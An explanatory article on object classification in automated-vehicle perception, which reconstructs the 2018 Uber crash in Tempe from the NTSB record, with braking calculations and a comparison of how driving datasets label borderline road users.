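# When safety hinges on category boundaries in autonomous vehicle perception

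## How an automated vehicle sorts what it senses and acts on it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with hardware and software that can do some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and laser sensors measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to control steering, throttle and braking. In many of these systems, the software first sorts the objects around the vehicle into a few classes: pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle and usually "other". The class often determines where the software predicts an object will go next, and therefore whether the vehicle brakes for it.

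The boundary between two classes therefore affects safety. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

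### Levels of automation and where they apply

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels by how the human and the vehicle divide the driving. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the vehicle helps with speed, steering or both, and the human has to supervise throughout. From Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. SAE counts detecting, recognising and classifying objects as part of that task, so an ADS has to classify objects itself.

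Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in how they handle trouble. A Level 3 system may hand the driving back to a human who is ready to take over. A Level 4 system must handle the problem itself, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop, and the people inside are passengers. Level 4 vehicles already carry paying riders. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists taxi and ride-hailing services in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, among other cities. Nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle, which would have to drive anywhere a competent human could.

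A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its designers built it for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. Uber's system in Tempe could engage only on routes the company had mapped beforehand. The company also limited testing to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but it set no limit on lighting, so the vehicles ran at night. The ODD matters for classification because it determines what the vehicle is likely to meet. An airport shuttle on a fenced track needs very few classes, but a robotaxi on a city street needs more because it meets wheelchairs, scooters, loose dogs and people carrying ladders.

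Under SAE's rules, having a human operator in the driver's seat did not lower the Tempe vehicle's automation level. The level is based on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a system designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

### From sensor returns to the brakes

Suppose a person is standing on the traffic side of a parked van as an ADS-equipped vehicle comes up the street at 30 mph. This example follows the steps of a modular system, which splits driving into separate stages, each feeding the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. In a report to Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) lists three: perception, decision and path planning, and execution and control. The order of work is much the same in both.

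An automated vehicle first senses its surroundings with lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar sends out laser light and times its return to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances. Radar does the same with radio waves; it measures speed well and keeps working in bad weather. Cameras supply colour and texture, and only they can read a sign or a traffic light. The Uber vehicle carried one lidar on the roof with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. The person by the van might appear to the software as a few dozen lidar points, a faint radar echo close to the van's much stronger one, and an upright patch of pixels.

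Detection groups these returns into an object and draws a box around it. The sensors deliver new data many times a second, so tracking then matches each current box to the corresponding box from a moment earlier. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, treats this matching as the central difficulty of tracking in busy scenes. The resulting record is called a track, and the past positions stored in it are the tracking history. The software uses that history to calculate speed and direction. If the box has moved 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the person is walking at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary pace.

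The software also assigns the object a class. The Uber system combined data from all three sensor types to classify an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

The prediction stage then estimates where the tracked object will go. The Uber software generated several possible paths for each object it had classified, using the object's tracking history and a typical goal for its class. The planner compares those paths with the vehicle's own. If they cross, the planner changes the vehicle's speed or course, and the control stage turns the new plan into brake and steering commands.

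A vehicle travelling at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres every second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the most that the Uber system would apply automatically, it needs about 13 metres to stop, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. A wrong classification or late prediction that delays braking by one second therefore roughly doubles the stopping distance.

The stages pass very little information to each other. Kapse points out that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, without the surrounding scene. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining the stages together, similarly criticizes interfaces that carry just position, velocity and a few related quantities. Suppose the camera image shows the van's side door open and a parcel on the road. A human driver would draw conclusions from these details, but a planner that receives only "pedestrian, 22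 metres ahead, stationary" doesn't get them, and it usually has no other information to correct the label if it is wrong.

Even so, engineers have kept this design for good reasons. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists easier debugging and the freedom to replace one component at a time. A modular system also helps anyone studying failures, because it logs a label for every object at every moment. Some newer systems drop the separate stages, and with them the explicit list of classes.

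### Scores, thresholds and the category boundary

A classifier produces a score for each class on its list, and a separate rule turns the scores into one answer.

In a common arrangement the network computes a raw number $z_i$ for each class $i$, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the system scores the person by the van as pedestrian 0.48, vehicle 0.42, bicyclist 0.06 and other 0.04. The simplest rule picks the class with the highest score, which is pedestrian. A tenth of a second later, a shadow falls across the van and the scores shift to pedestrian 0.44 and vehicle 0.46, with the other two unchanged. The same rule now picks vehicle, even though the person hasn't moved and the evidence has barely changed.

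The category boundary is where the rule's output changes from one label to another. Under the highest-score rule, the boundary between pedestrian and vehicle lies where their scores tie, at $z_{\text{ped}} = z_{\text{veh}}$. On either side, the output is a complete label that looks confident, however narrow the margin between the scores.

Other rules put the boundary elsewhere. A designer could have the system choose "pedestrian" whenever that class scores at least 0.3 and otherwise choose the highest-scoring class. That rule would label the person a pedestrian at both moments in the example. Or the designer could require a score of at least 0.6 for any named class and use "other" when none reaches it, which would label the person "other" at both moments. The network and its scores are the same under every rule, so someone who inspected only the network could not tell how the vehicle would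 label this person.

With just two classes the shift is easy to compute. A threshold $t$ on the pedestrian score puts the boundary at

$$z_{\text{ped}} - z_{\text{veh}} = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.5$ the right-hand side is zero, which is the tie again. For $t = 0.3$ it is about −0.85, so objects between the two thresholds now count as pedestrians instead of vehicles. Some will be people whom the old rule missed, but others will be wing mirrors and wheelie bins, and the vehicle will slow for them needlessly. No setting of $t$ removes both kinds of mistake unless the scores separate people from everything else perfectly. A score of 0.48 also doesn't mean that 48 per cent of objects with that score are pedestrians, unless engineers have checked the scores against real frequencies and corrected them.

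A designer could avoid forcing a single answer so early. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a modular system that passes probabilities from stage to stage. Those probabilities concern another vehicle's intent, its future path and the positions of both vehicles, but a system could pass class scores along in the same way, so that the planner received "0.48 pedestrian, 0.42 vehicle" and could allow for both. This softens the boundary and probably helps, but a boundary remains because the vehicle must eventually either brake or not, and some value of the scores has to separate the two.

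### Why the class changes what the vehicle does

Class-dependent behaviour is a response that changes with an object's class, such as a predicted path, a passing distance or a decision to brake.

Designers want an ADS to respond differently to different kinds of object because objects in the same place can behave differently. A parked car one metre from the vehicle's path will almost certainly still be there in three seconds. A person in that spot, at walking pace, could be in the path in about 0.7 seconds. At 30 mph the vehicle covers less than ten metres in that time, which is too short a distance to stop. So it makes sense to slow down early for the person, who could otherwise be killed, but not for the car, because slowing for every parked car would mean crawling down every residential street.

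Uber's software could make quite different predictions from the same sensor returns, depending on which of four classes it assigned to the object. According to the NTSB, when the software detected an object in a travel lane and classified it as a vehicle, it generally gave the object the goal of moving with the traffic in that lane. It gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it might still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if it kept detecting and classifying them as a pedestrian. It also gave no goal to an object classified as "other". It treated that object's current position as fixed and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it lay directly in the automated vehicle's path.

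Sometimes a vehicle can proceed only once an object has been classified. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The vehicle has determined the object's size and position but not its class. A human elsewhere looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. SAE calls this remote assistance.

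### Four different errors

*SoK* (2025), a study of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists the facts about the world that a planner uses, including whether an obstacle exists, where it is, what class it belongs to and where it will go. The software can get each of these wrong separately, and it could make any of these errors about the person by the van.

Suppose first that the lidar points from the person merge with those from the van, and the software draws one large box around both. The planner's list then contains a van and no person. This is a detection failure that no choice of classes would have prevented.

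The software may instead detect the person and label them correctly but place the box a metre and a half too far over, on the pavement behind the van. Any path predicted for the person then starts in the wrong place, and the van may appear to block it.

In another version, the system draws a box of the right size in the right place but misclassifies the object as a "vehicle". The prediction stage then forecasts that the object will stay at the kerb, as its designers intended for a stationary vehicle there.

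Finally, the software can correctly identify a pedestrian and locate them beside the van, but predict that they will stay put when they actually walk out. This is a misprediction, and a human driver could easily have made it too.

In all four cases the vehicle keeps going at 30 mph and a bystander couldn't tell the cases apart, but the repairs have little in common. Failed detection calls for better sensors or better separation of neighbouring objects, while misplacement calls for work on calibration and distance estimates. Engineers revisit the list of classes, the training examples or the decision rule when the class is wrong, and the model of how people move when the prediction is wrong.

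Errors also spread from one stage to the next, which Kapse counts among the main weaknesses of modular designs. Since the predicted path depends on the class, the software will often mispredict the path of a person it has misclassified, and the log will contain both errors. But if it labels a van as a lorry and handles vans and lorries alike, the mistake has no effect on the road. A wrong class does harm only through behaviour that depends on the class, so the boundaries that deserve most attention are those where that behaviour differs most between the two sides.

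### Who investigates, and who can order a change

To tell these errors apart after a crash, investigators need the vehicle's data and the authority to obtain it. In the United States, two federal bodies do most of this work, and their powers are very different.

The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates accidents in every mode of transport, determines their probable causes and issues recommendations. It does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The Tempe crash is so well documented because the NTSB obtained from Uber a full record of what the software had detected, how it had classified what it detected and what it had planned.

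NHTSA, the regulator within the Department of Transportation, sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles, which for an ADS may only require new software. Companies must also report a crash to NHTSA if an ADS was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The states handle driver licensing and traffic law, as Balk (2026) explains in *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities*.

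Much of NHTSA's work comes after a vehicle is on the road. Tesla had itself certified that its Cybercab met the federal standards, and the agency opened an audit of that certification the day the vehicle began commercial service in September 2026 (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Recalls also come after deployment. The robotaxi company Waymo filed two in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). That same month, the agency was checking whether an earlier Waymo recall had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

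The NTSB cannot order any of this. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that, after the Tempe crash, it recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. In March 2026, more than six years later, the Congressional Research Service still described the assessments as voluntary, and thirty-three companies had submitted one.

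## The 2018 Tempe crash: what each classification made the car do

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking across North Mill Avenue in Tempe from the median to the far kerb, pushing a bicycle at her left side. There was no crosswalk at that point. She had to cross two left-turn lanes, then the left through lane, then the right through lane. Uber's test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right through lane at about 44 mph. The ADS had been driving for 19 minutes, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and none of the car's sensors reported a fault.

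The NTSB used Uber's data to build a timeline of each change in how the software classified Herzberg and in the path it predicted for her. Each entry applies until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class (sensor) | Predicted path | Car's response to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | None |
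| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns (lidar) | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left through lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
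| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after it.

In the timeline, the software never classifies Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicts that she will cross the road. When the radar first detected her, she was 350 feet ahead and about ten feet out from the median. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just stepped into the left through lane. A vehicle in that lane would normally drive along it, so the software predicted that she would travel north, beside the Uber car and out of its way.

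The entry at 1.5 seconds is particularly bad because the software's plan took the car towards the space she was about to enter. The software now placed her partly in the car's lane but classified her as a stationary "other" object, and it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. It kept treating that plan as valid for two more data points.

### The rules behind the predictions

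Uber's software predicted Herzberg's path from her tracking history and the goal assigned to her class. That goal was wrong or missing, and the software kept losing her tracking history.

The software lost the history because it was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. The NTSB notes that the system kept tracking Herzberg until the crash. But between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, her class changed several times, and each change left the predictor without her earlier positions.

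Those positions would have been informative. If we assume, as an idealisation, that the car hit her in the middle of its lane, she had covered about 30 feet of road in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk straight across. Parked and northbound vehicles don't move sideways like that. At 3.9 seconds, the software had only three-tenths of a second of history, which covered half a metre of that movement. At 2.5 seconds it had a tenth of a second, or 16 centimetres.

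The software assigned goals by class. It generally gave a bicycle or vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following the lane, but it gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The NTSB explains in a footnote that if the software can't identify an object, it can't infer the object's general direction of travel either. That is sensible, but treating the object as stationary is also a prediction, and quite a confident one to make about something unknown in the middle of a road.

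The rules did not produce the same result every time. The system predicted a static path when it newly labelled the pedestrian a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, but a path along the car's lane when it did so again at 1.2 seconds. The NTSB says only that prediction depended on many factors beyond those in its table.

The software also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could probably still classify them as pedestrians. Accounts of the crash often claim that it could not. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published when the investigators released their files, reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. That claim has some support in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical file on the car's software, which states that the system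 never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats the sentence, but its analysis also states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians crossing midblock and only failed to give them a goal of crossing. The software could also predict a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, which would make no sense if it could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

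### Why the car held back its brakes

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software's predictions gave the car no reason to brake. Then the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle and placed her squarely in the car's lane. The car could no longer steer around her, and a second set of rules began to apply.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a rate called jerk. At that rate, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 metres per second squared.

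When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression." During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Every automatic braking system has to trade false alarms against misses, and Uber managed that trade-off by relying on the operator.

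The car did not alert the operator when the suppression began, according to the NTSB's final report, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it did.

After the second was up, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake at the maximum just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. In Herzberg's case, only 0.2 seconds were left, too little time to avoid the collision, so the software was set to slow the car gradually. Because of a communication delay, the investigators could not tell whether that slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The car lost a few miles per hour in the final seconds, but it had started slowing for a right turn at the next intersection.

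Many later accounts, such as the AI safety and security survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), say only that emergency braking was disabled. This wording is close to that of the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, in which Uber explained that the car did not perform emergency braking under computer control, to avoid erratic behaviour. The final report replaced that explanation with the more detailed rules and corrected some numbers. The preliminary version had put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and the braking threshold at 6.5 metres per second squared. Volvo's own braking system, however, was off.

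### How much braking would have been enough

How hard the car needed to brake at each moment is easy to estimate. The figures that follow are an idealised calculation and not a finding of the investigators. A car with speed $v$ and distance $d$ left stops just in time if it brakes steadily at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The speeds come from the car's log. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact come from the NTSB, and the others are calculated from the logged speeds between each moment and the impact.

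| Seconds before impact | Class at the time | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | 19.8 | 107 | 1.8 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | 20.0 | 74 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | 19.9 | 48 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Other | 19.6 | 28 | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | 19.3 | 22 | 8.4 |

The car could have stopped with well under half the braking Uber allowed if it had braked 3.9 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it needed more than the limit of 7 m/s².

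Tempe police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, or about 9 metres per second squared. Full braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped it in about 21 metres, with a metre and a half to spare. That assumes the brakes reach full force instantly, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin.

The jerk limit made a larger difference than the deceleration limit of 7 m/s². While braking builds up at a constant jerk $j$ from an initial speed $v$, the car's speed after $t$ seconds is $v - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2$ and the distance it has covered is $vt - \tfrac{1}{6}jt^3$. With a jerk of 5 m/s³, a complete stop from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. With a jerk of 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, a stop takes about 31 metres and the car could have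 started braking as late as about 1.7 seconds before impact. Under the limits in force that night, the last timeline entry that left time for a full stop was at 2.5 seconds, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

Suppose the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds without any pause. With a jerk of 5, it would have reached Herzberg after 1.23 seconds, before its braking reached 7 metres per second squared, and hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With a jerk of 20, it would have reached full permitted braking after about a third of a second and hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy it has at 39. The 35 and 23 mph figures assume the car wasn't already braking. It was in fact slowing gently for its turn, and including that lowers them to about 30 and 22 mph.

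### Changing one rule at a time

The NTSB published no simulation that changed only one rule, so readers have to infer each rule's effect from the timeline.

Keeping the tracking history when the class changed would probably have averted the crash. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the software would have had more than a second of steady sideways movement on record, whatever it called the object, and a straight line through those positions leads into the car's lane. Stopping from there would have required braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility in AI-based safety-critical systems, also treats the lost path information as central to the software's failure. The outcome is uncertain because the software weighed history against the goal it assigned to each class, and nobody outside Uber knows how. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds it had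 a little history and still predicted that the pedestrian would follow the lane. A full second of history should have counted for more, but that is a guess.

Letting the software predict motion for "other" objects would have helped less. Herzberg was classified as "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, and in that second the software could have estimated her speed and perhaps begun to slow the car. But when her class changed to "vehicle", the software discarded her tracking history and would have treated her as stationary again. The same problem would have arisen at 1.5 seconds, when she was reclassified as "other", again with no history. A stricter rule, under which the car slows for any unknown object in a neighbouring lane, might have worked, but the car would have slowed often.

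Giving pedestrians a possible goal of crossing midblock would have made no difference in this crash by itself, because the software assigned goals by class and never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB rightly lists the missing goal among the system's limitations, since it could have endangered a correctly classified pedestrian on another occasion.

Changing only one of the braking rules would not have been enough either. Without action suppression, the software would have determined 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and it would have immediately sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown. The operator would have heard the alert a second earlier, while looking down. She would have had about a tenth of a second to start full braking, which is faster than anyone can react, though she might have managed to swerve. If Uber had kept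 action suppression but permitted full braking to reduce the severity of a crash, braking would have started 0.2 seconds before impact and reduced the impact speed by less than 1 mph, even with a higher jerk limit. Raising only the jerk limit would have left the one-second delay in place.

With all three braking rules changed, the car would still have hit her at about 23 mph. So within Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, the rules mostly affected how hard the car hit her. The car had already lost its chance to miss her because of its earlier predictions. A system that could brake harder would have had a little more time to avoid her.

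### What Volvo's and Uber's simulations found

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's City Safety, which could warn the driver of a collision with a pedestrian or bicyclist and brake by itself. Uber had it switch off whenever the ADS was engaged, which Volvo had made possible. Both companies told the NTSB that this was done because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between two braking commands.

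Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on the crash videos. In the simulation, the system detected her on a collision course at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

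Volvo made the car and was a party to the investigation, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The crash was also at the limit of City Safety's pedestrian function, which worked up to 43 mph. The car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, which repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, which seems about as strong a conclusion as the tests support.

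Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had gradually shortened and then removed the action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, and allowed emergency braking even when it would only reduce the impact. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on, after Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and the two companies had agreed which braking command takes priority. Each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera alerted both that person and a supervisor.

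The NTSB asked Uber what its software changes would have done, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It then predicted that she would cross and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash. Uber's result is physically plausible, because stopping within 88 metres requires a deceleration of only about 2.3 metres per second squared.

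The re-simulation is weaker evidence about the new rules than it seems. The NTSB notes that the September version contained other changes, and its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions improved software for detecting pedestrians and bicycles. In the re-simulation, the car classified the pedestrian correctly early on. Neither a longer memory nor a new goal for pedestrians would obviously produce that, so better perception must explain part of the result. Uber did not report how the new rules would have handled the old, unstable classifications. It was also testing its repairs on the one crash they had to handle correctly.

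Uber told the investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. At that time, its cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

### The probable cause, and the argument about it

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported that the NTSB's board voted 3–0 on the cause. The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". Her video-service account had been streaming a television show for the whole drive. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator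 would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting.

The operator denied watching television. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction at that time. According to *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green's essay on the investigation, she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work.

The board found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and it had no standalone operational safety division. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman,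 called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Prosecutors had said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

Green objects to the software's absence from that list. He says the software had three faults: it failed to identify Herzberg for more than four seconds, it did not ask the operator to take over while there was time, and it then waited another second by design. He also argues that the ranking is misleading because the NTSB follows a tradition in transport safety of calling the last event before a crash its probable cause and everything earlier a contributing factor. If so, the operator comes first because she was the last one who could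 have prevented the crash, and the order does not show how much each factor mattered.

Green is less precise about the software than about the people. He writes that it finally identified the pedestrian at 1.2 seconds, when it had classified her as a bicycle. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on the trade-off between speed and accuracy in automated vehicles, also treats the software as a major factor in the crash, and blames sensors that disagreed about whether a pedestrian was there until it was too late. That explanation doesn't fit the timeline well. After the radar's first detection, every classification came from the lidar. The lidar's classifications changed over time, and the sensors never settled on a pedestrian.

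The NTSB treated the software as it did because Uber's ADS was a developmental system, which could be expected to make mistakes. Classifying objects is hard for any ADS, so the danger of those mistakes depends on the safeguards around the software: an attentive operator, a second operator, and a separate braking system. Uber had weakened or removed each of these. It also had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met people crossing midblock, and the company trained them for this. The board's findings, unlike its statement of probable cause, do name the software. They fault Uber for not managing the risk of a system that could not correctly classify a pedestrian crossing midblock or predict her path.

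This reasoning is convincing for the misclassification. A laser return from a person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify, and a company that puts an unfinished classifier on the road has to assume it will sometimes be wrong. The reasoning is less convincing for the rules that turned a wrong class into a wrong path. Engineers chose to drop an object's history when its class changed and to treat unknown objects as stationary. Neither rule was a limit of what the sensors could see or a network could learn. Engineers could have found the problem without any road testing by asking, in a design review, what the car would do if an object's class kept changing.

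## Choosing the classes: taxonomy design and borderline road users

Uber's software had only four classes, and a woman pushing a bicycle was close to the boundary between two of them. Designers have to decide which class such a person belongs to long before a vehicle encounters one. They record that decision in the taxonomy, which lists all the classes and gives rules for assigning borderline cases. Annotators follow those rules when they label the classifier's training examples.

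A good taxonomy for driving groups objects by how the vehicle should respond to them. Two objects may share a class only if the vehicle should treat them alike wherever the class affects its behaviour. Red and blue cars can share a class even though a camera can tell them apart, but an adult and a six-year-old at the kerb arguably need separate classes because the child is more likely to run out.

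### What it costs to merge two groups

Suppose a designer puts everyone with a bicycle in one class, whether they ride it or push it. In an invented thousand encounters, 900 people ride and 100 push. Nine of the riders cross the vehicle's path, and so do 60 of the people pushing, who are mostly trying to reach the other side of the road. If the software predicts that everyone in the class will follow the lane, its overall error rate is 6.9 per cent, but it is wrong about 1 per cent of riders and 60 per cent of people pushing.

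The two groups also move at very different speeds. In the driving dataset nuScenes, Caesar, Bankiti, Lang and colleagues (2020) measured average speeds of 1.3 metres per second for moving pedestrians and 4 for moving bicycles. In two seconds, a rider at that speed travels 8 metres down the lane, while someone pushing a bicycle across the road at walking pace covers 2.6 metres, most of the width of a lane.

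Splitting the class lets the software predict that people pushing bicycles will cross. It is then wrong about the 40 who don't and the same nine riders, which makes 49 errors instead of 69. Overall accuracy rises by only two percentage points, but the software now makes 40 needless slowdowns instead of missing the 60 crossings.

If each slowdown counts as 1 penalty point and each missed crossing as 50, the merged class with the lane-following prediction totals 3,450 points per thousand encounters. The split totals 550, from nine missed crossings and 100 slowdowns. Keeping the merged class and slowing down for everyone in it totals 1,000. So a merged class need not be dangerous if the designer chooses a response that suits its most vulnerable members, but the vehicle then loses time slowing down for everyone else.

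In general, let $L(a,k)$ be the average cost of response $a$ to an object of kind $k$, and let $q$ be the share of the second kind in the merged class. If the designer always picks the best available response, merging costs

$$\Delta = \min_a\big[(1-q)L(a,1)+qL(a,2)\big]-\big[(1-q)\min_a L(a,1)+q\min_a L(a,2)\big]$$

per encounter. This is never negative, and it is zero when one response is best for both kinds. In the example it is 0.45 units. If a missed crossing cost 200 units instead of 50, the vehicle should slow for riders as well, and the split would gain nothing. Whether two groups belong together therefore depends partly on how heavily the designer weighs a crash against a delay.

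A vehicle can also compensate for a coarse class with other measurements, such as speed. After a second of tracking, the difference between 1.3 and 4 metres per second is easy to measure, and a predictor that uses it has less need for separate classes. The class matters most when the vehicle has only just detected someone, or when the software discards the tracking history, as it did in Tempe.

### How four datasets label the same people

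Companies rarely publish the taxonomies their vehicles use, so the best public evidence comes from research datasets, in which annotators have drawn a labelled box around each object in recorded driving scenes. Researchers score detectors by comparing the detectors' boxes with the annotators'.

KITTI (2012) is the oldest of the four best-known datasets. Voxel51's *Step 4*, a labelling tutorial, lists eight KITTI classes: car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and "misc". Waymo's *Perception* page lists four classes of boxed object in the Waymo Open Dataset: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. nuScenes has 23 classes. Argoverse 2, which Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) built at the self-driving company Argo AI, has 30.

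The table compares the three newer datasets' labels for some borderline road users. "Not scored" marks classes that annotators label but the detection benchmark excludes.

| Road user | nuScenes | Waymo Open Dataset | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian, with a separate bicycle | Pedestrian, with the bicycle outside the box | Pedestrian, with a separate bicycle |
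| Wheelchair user | Wheelchair (not scored) | No specific rule | Wheelchair |
| Child in a stroller | Stroller (not scored) | Child, boxed separately from the adult | Stroller |
| Kick-scooter rider | Personal mobility (not scored) | Pedestrian, with the scooter inside the box | Wheeled rider, with a wheeled device |
| Dog | Animal (not scored) | No boxed class | Dog |
| Deer | Animal (not scored) | No boxed class | Animal (not scored) |

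KITTI has no named class for wheelchairs, strollers, scooters or animals.

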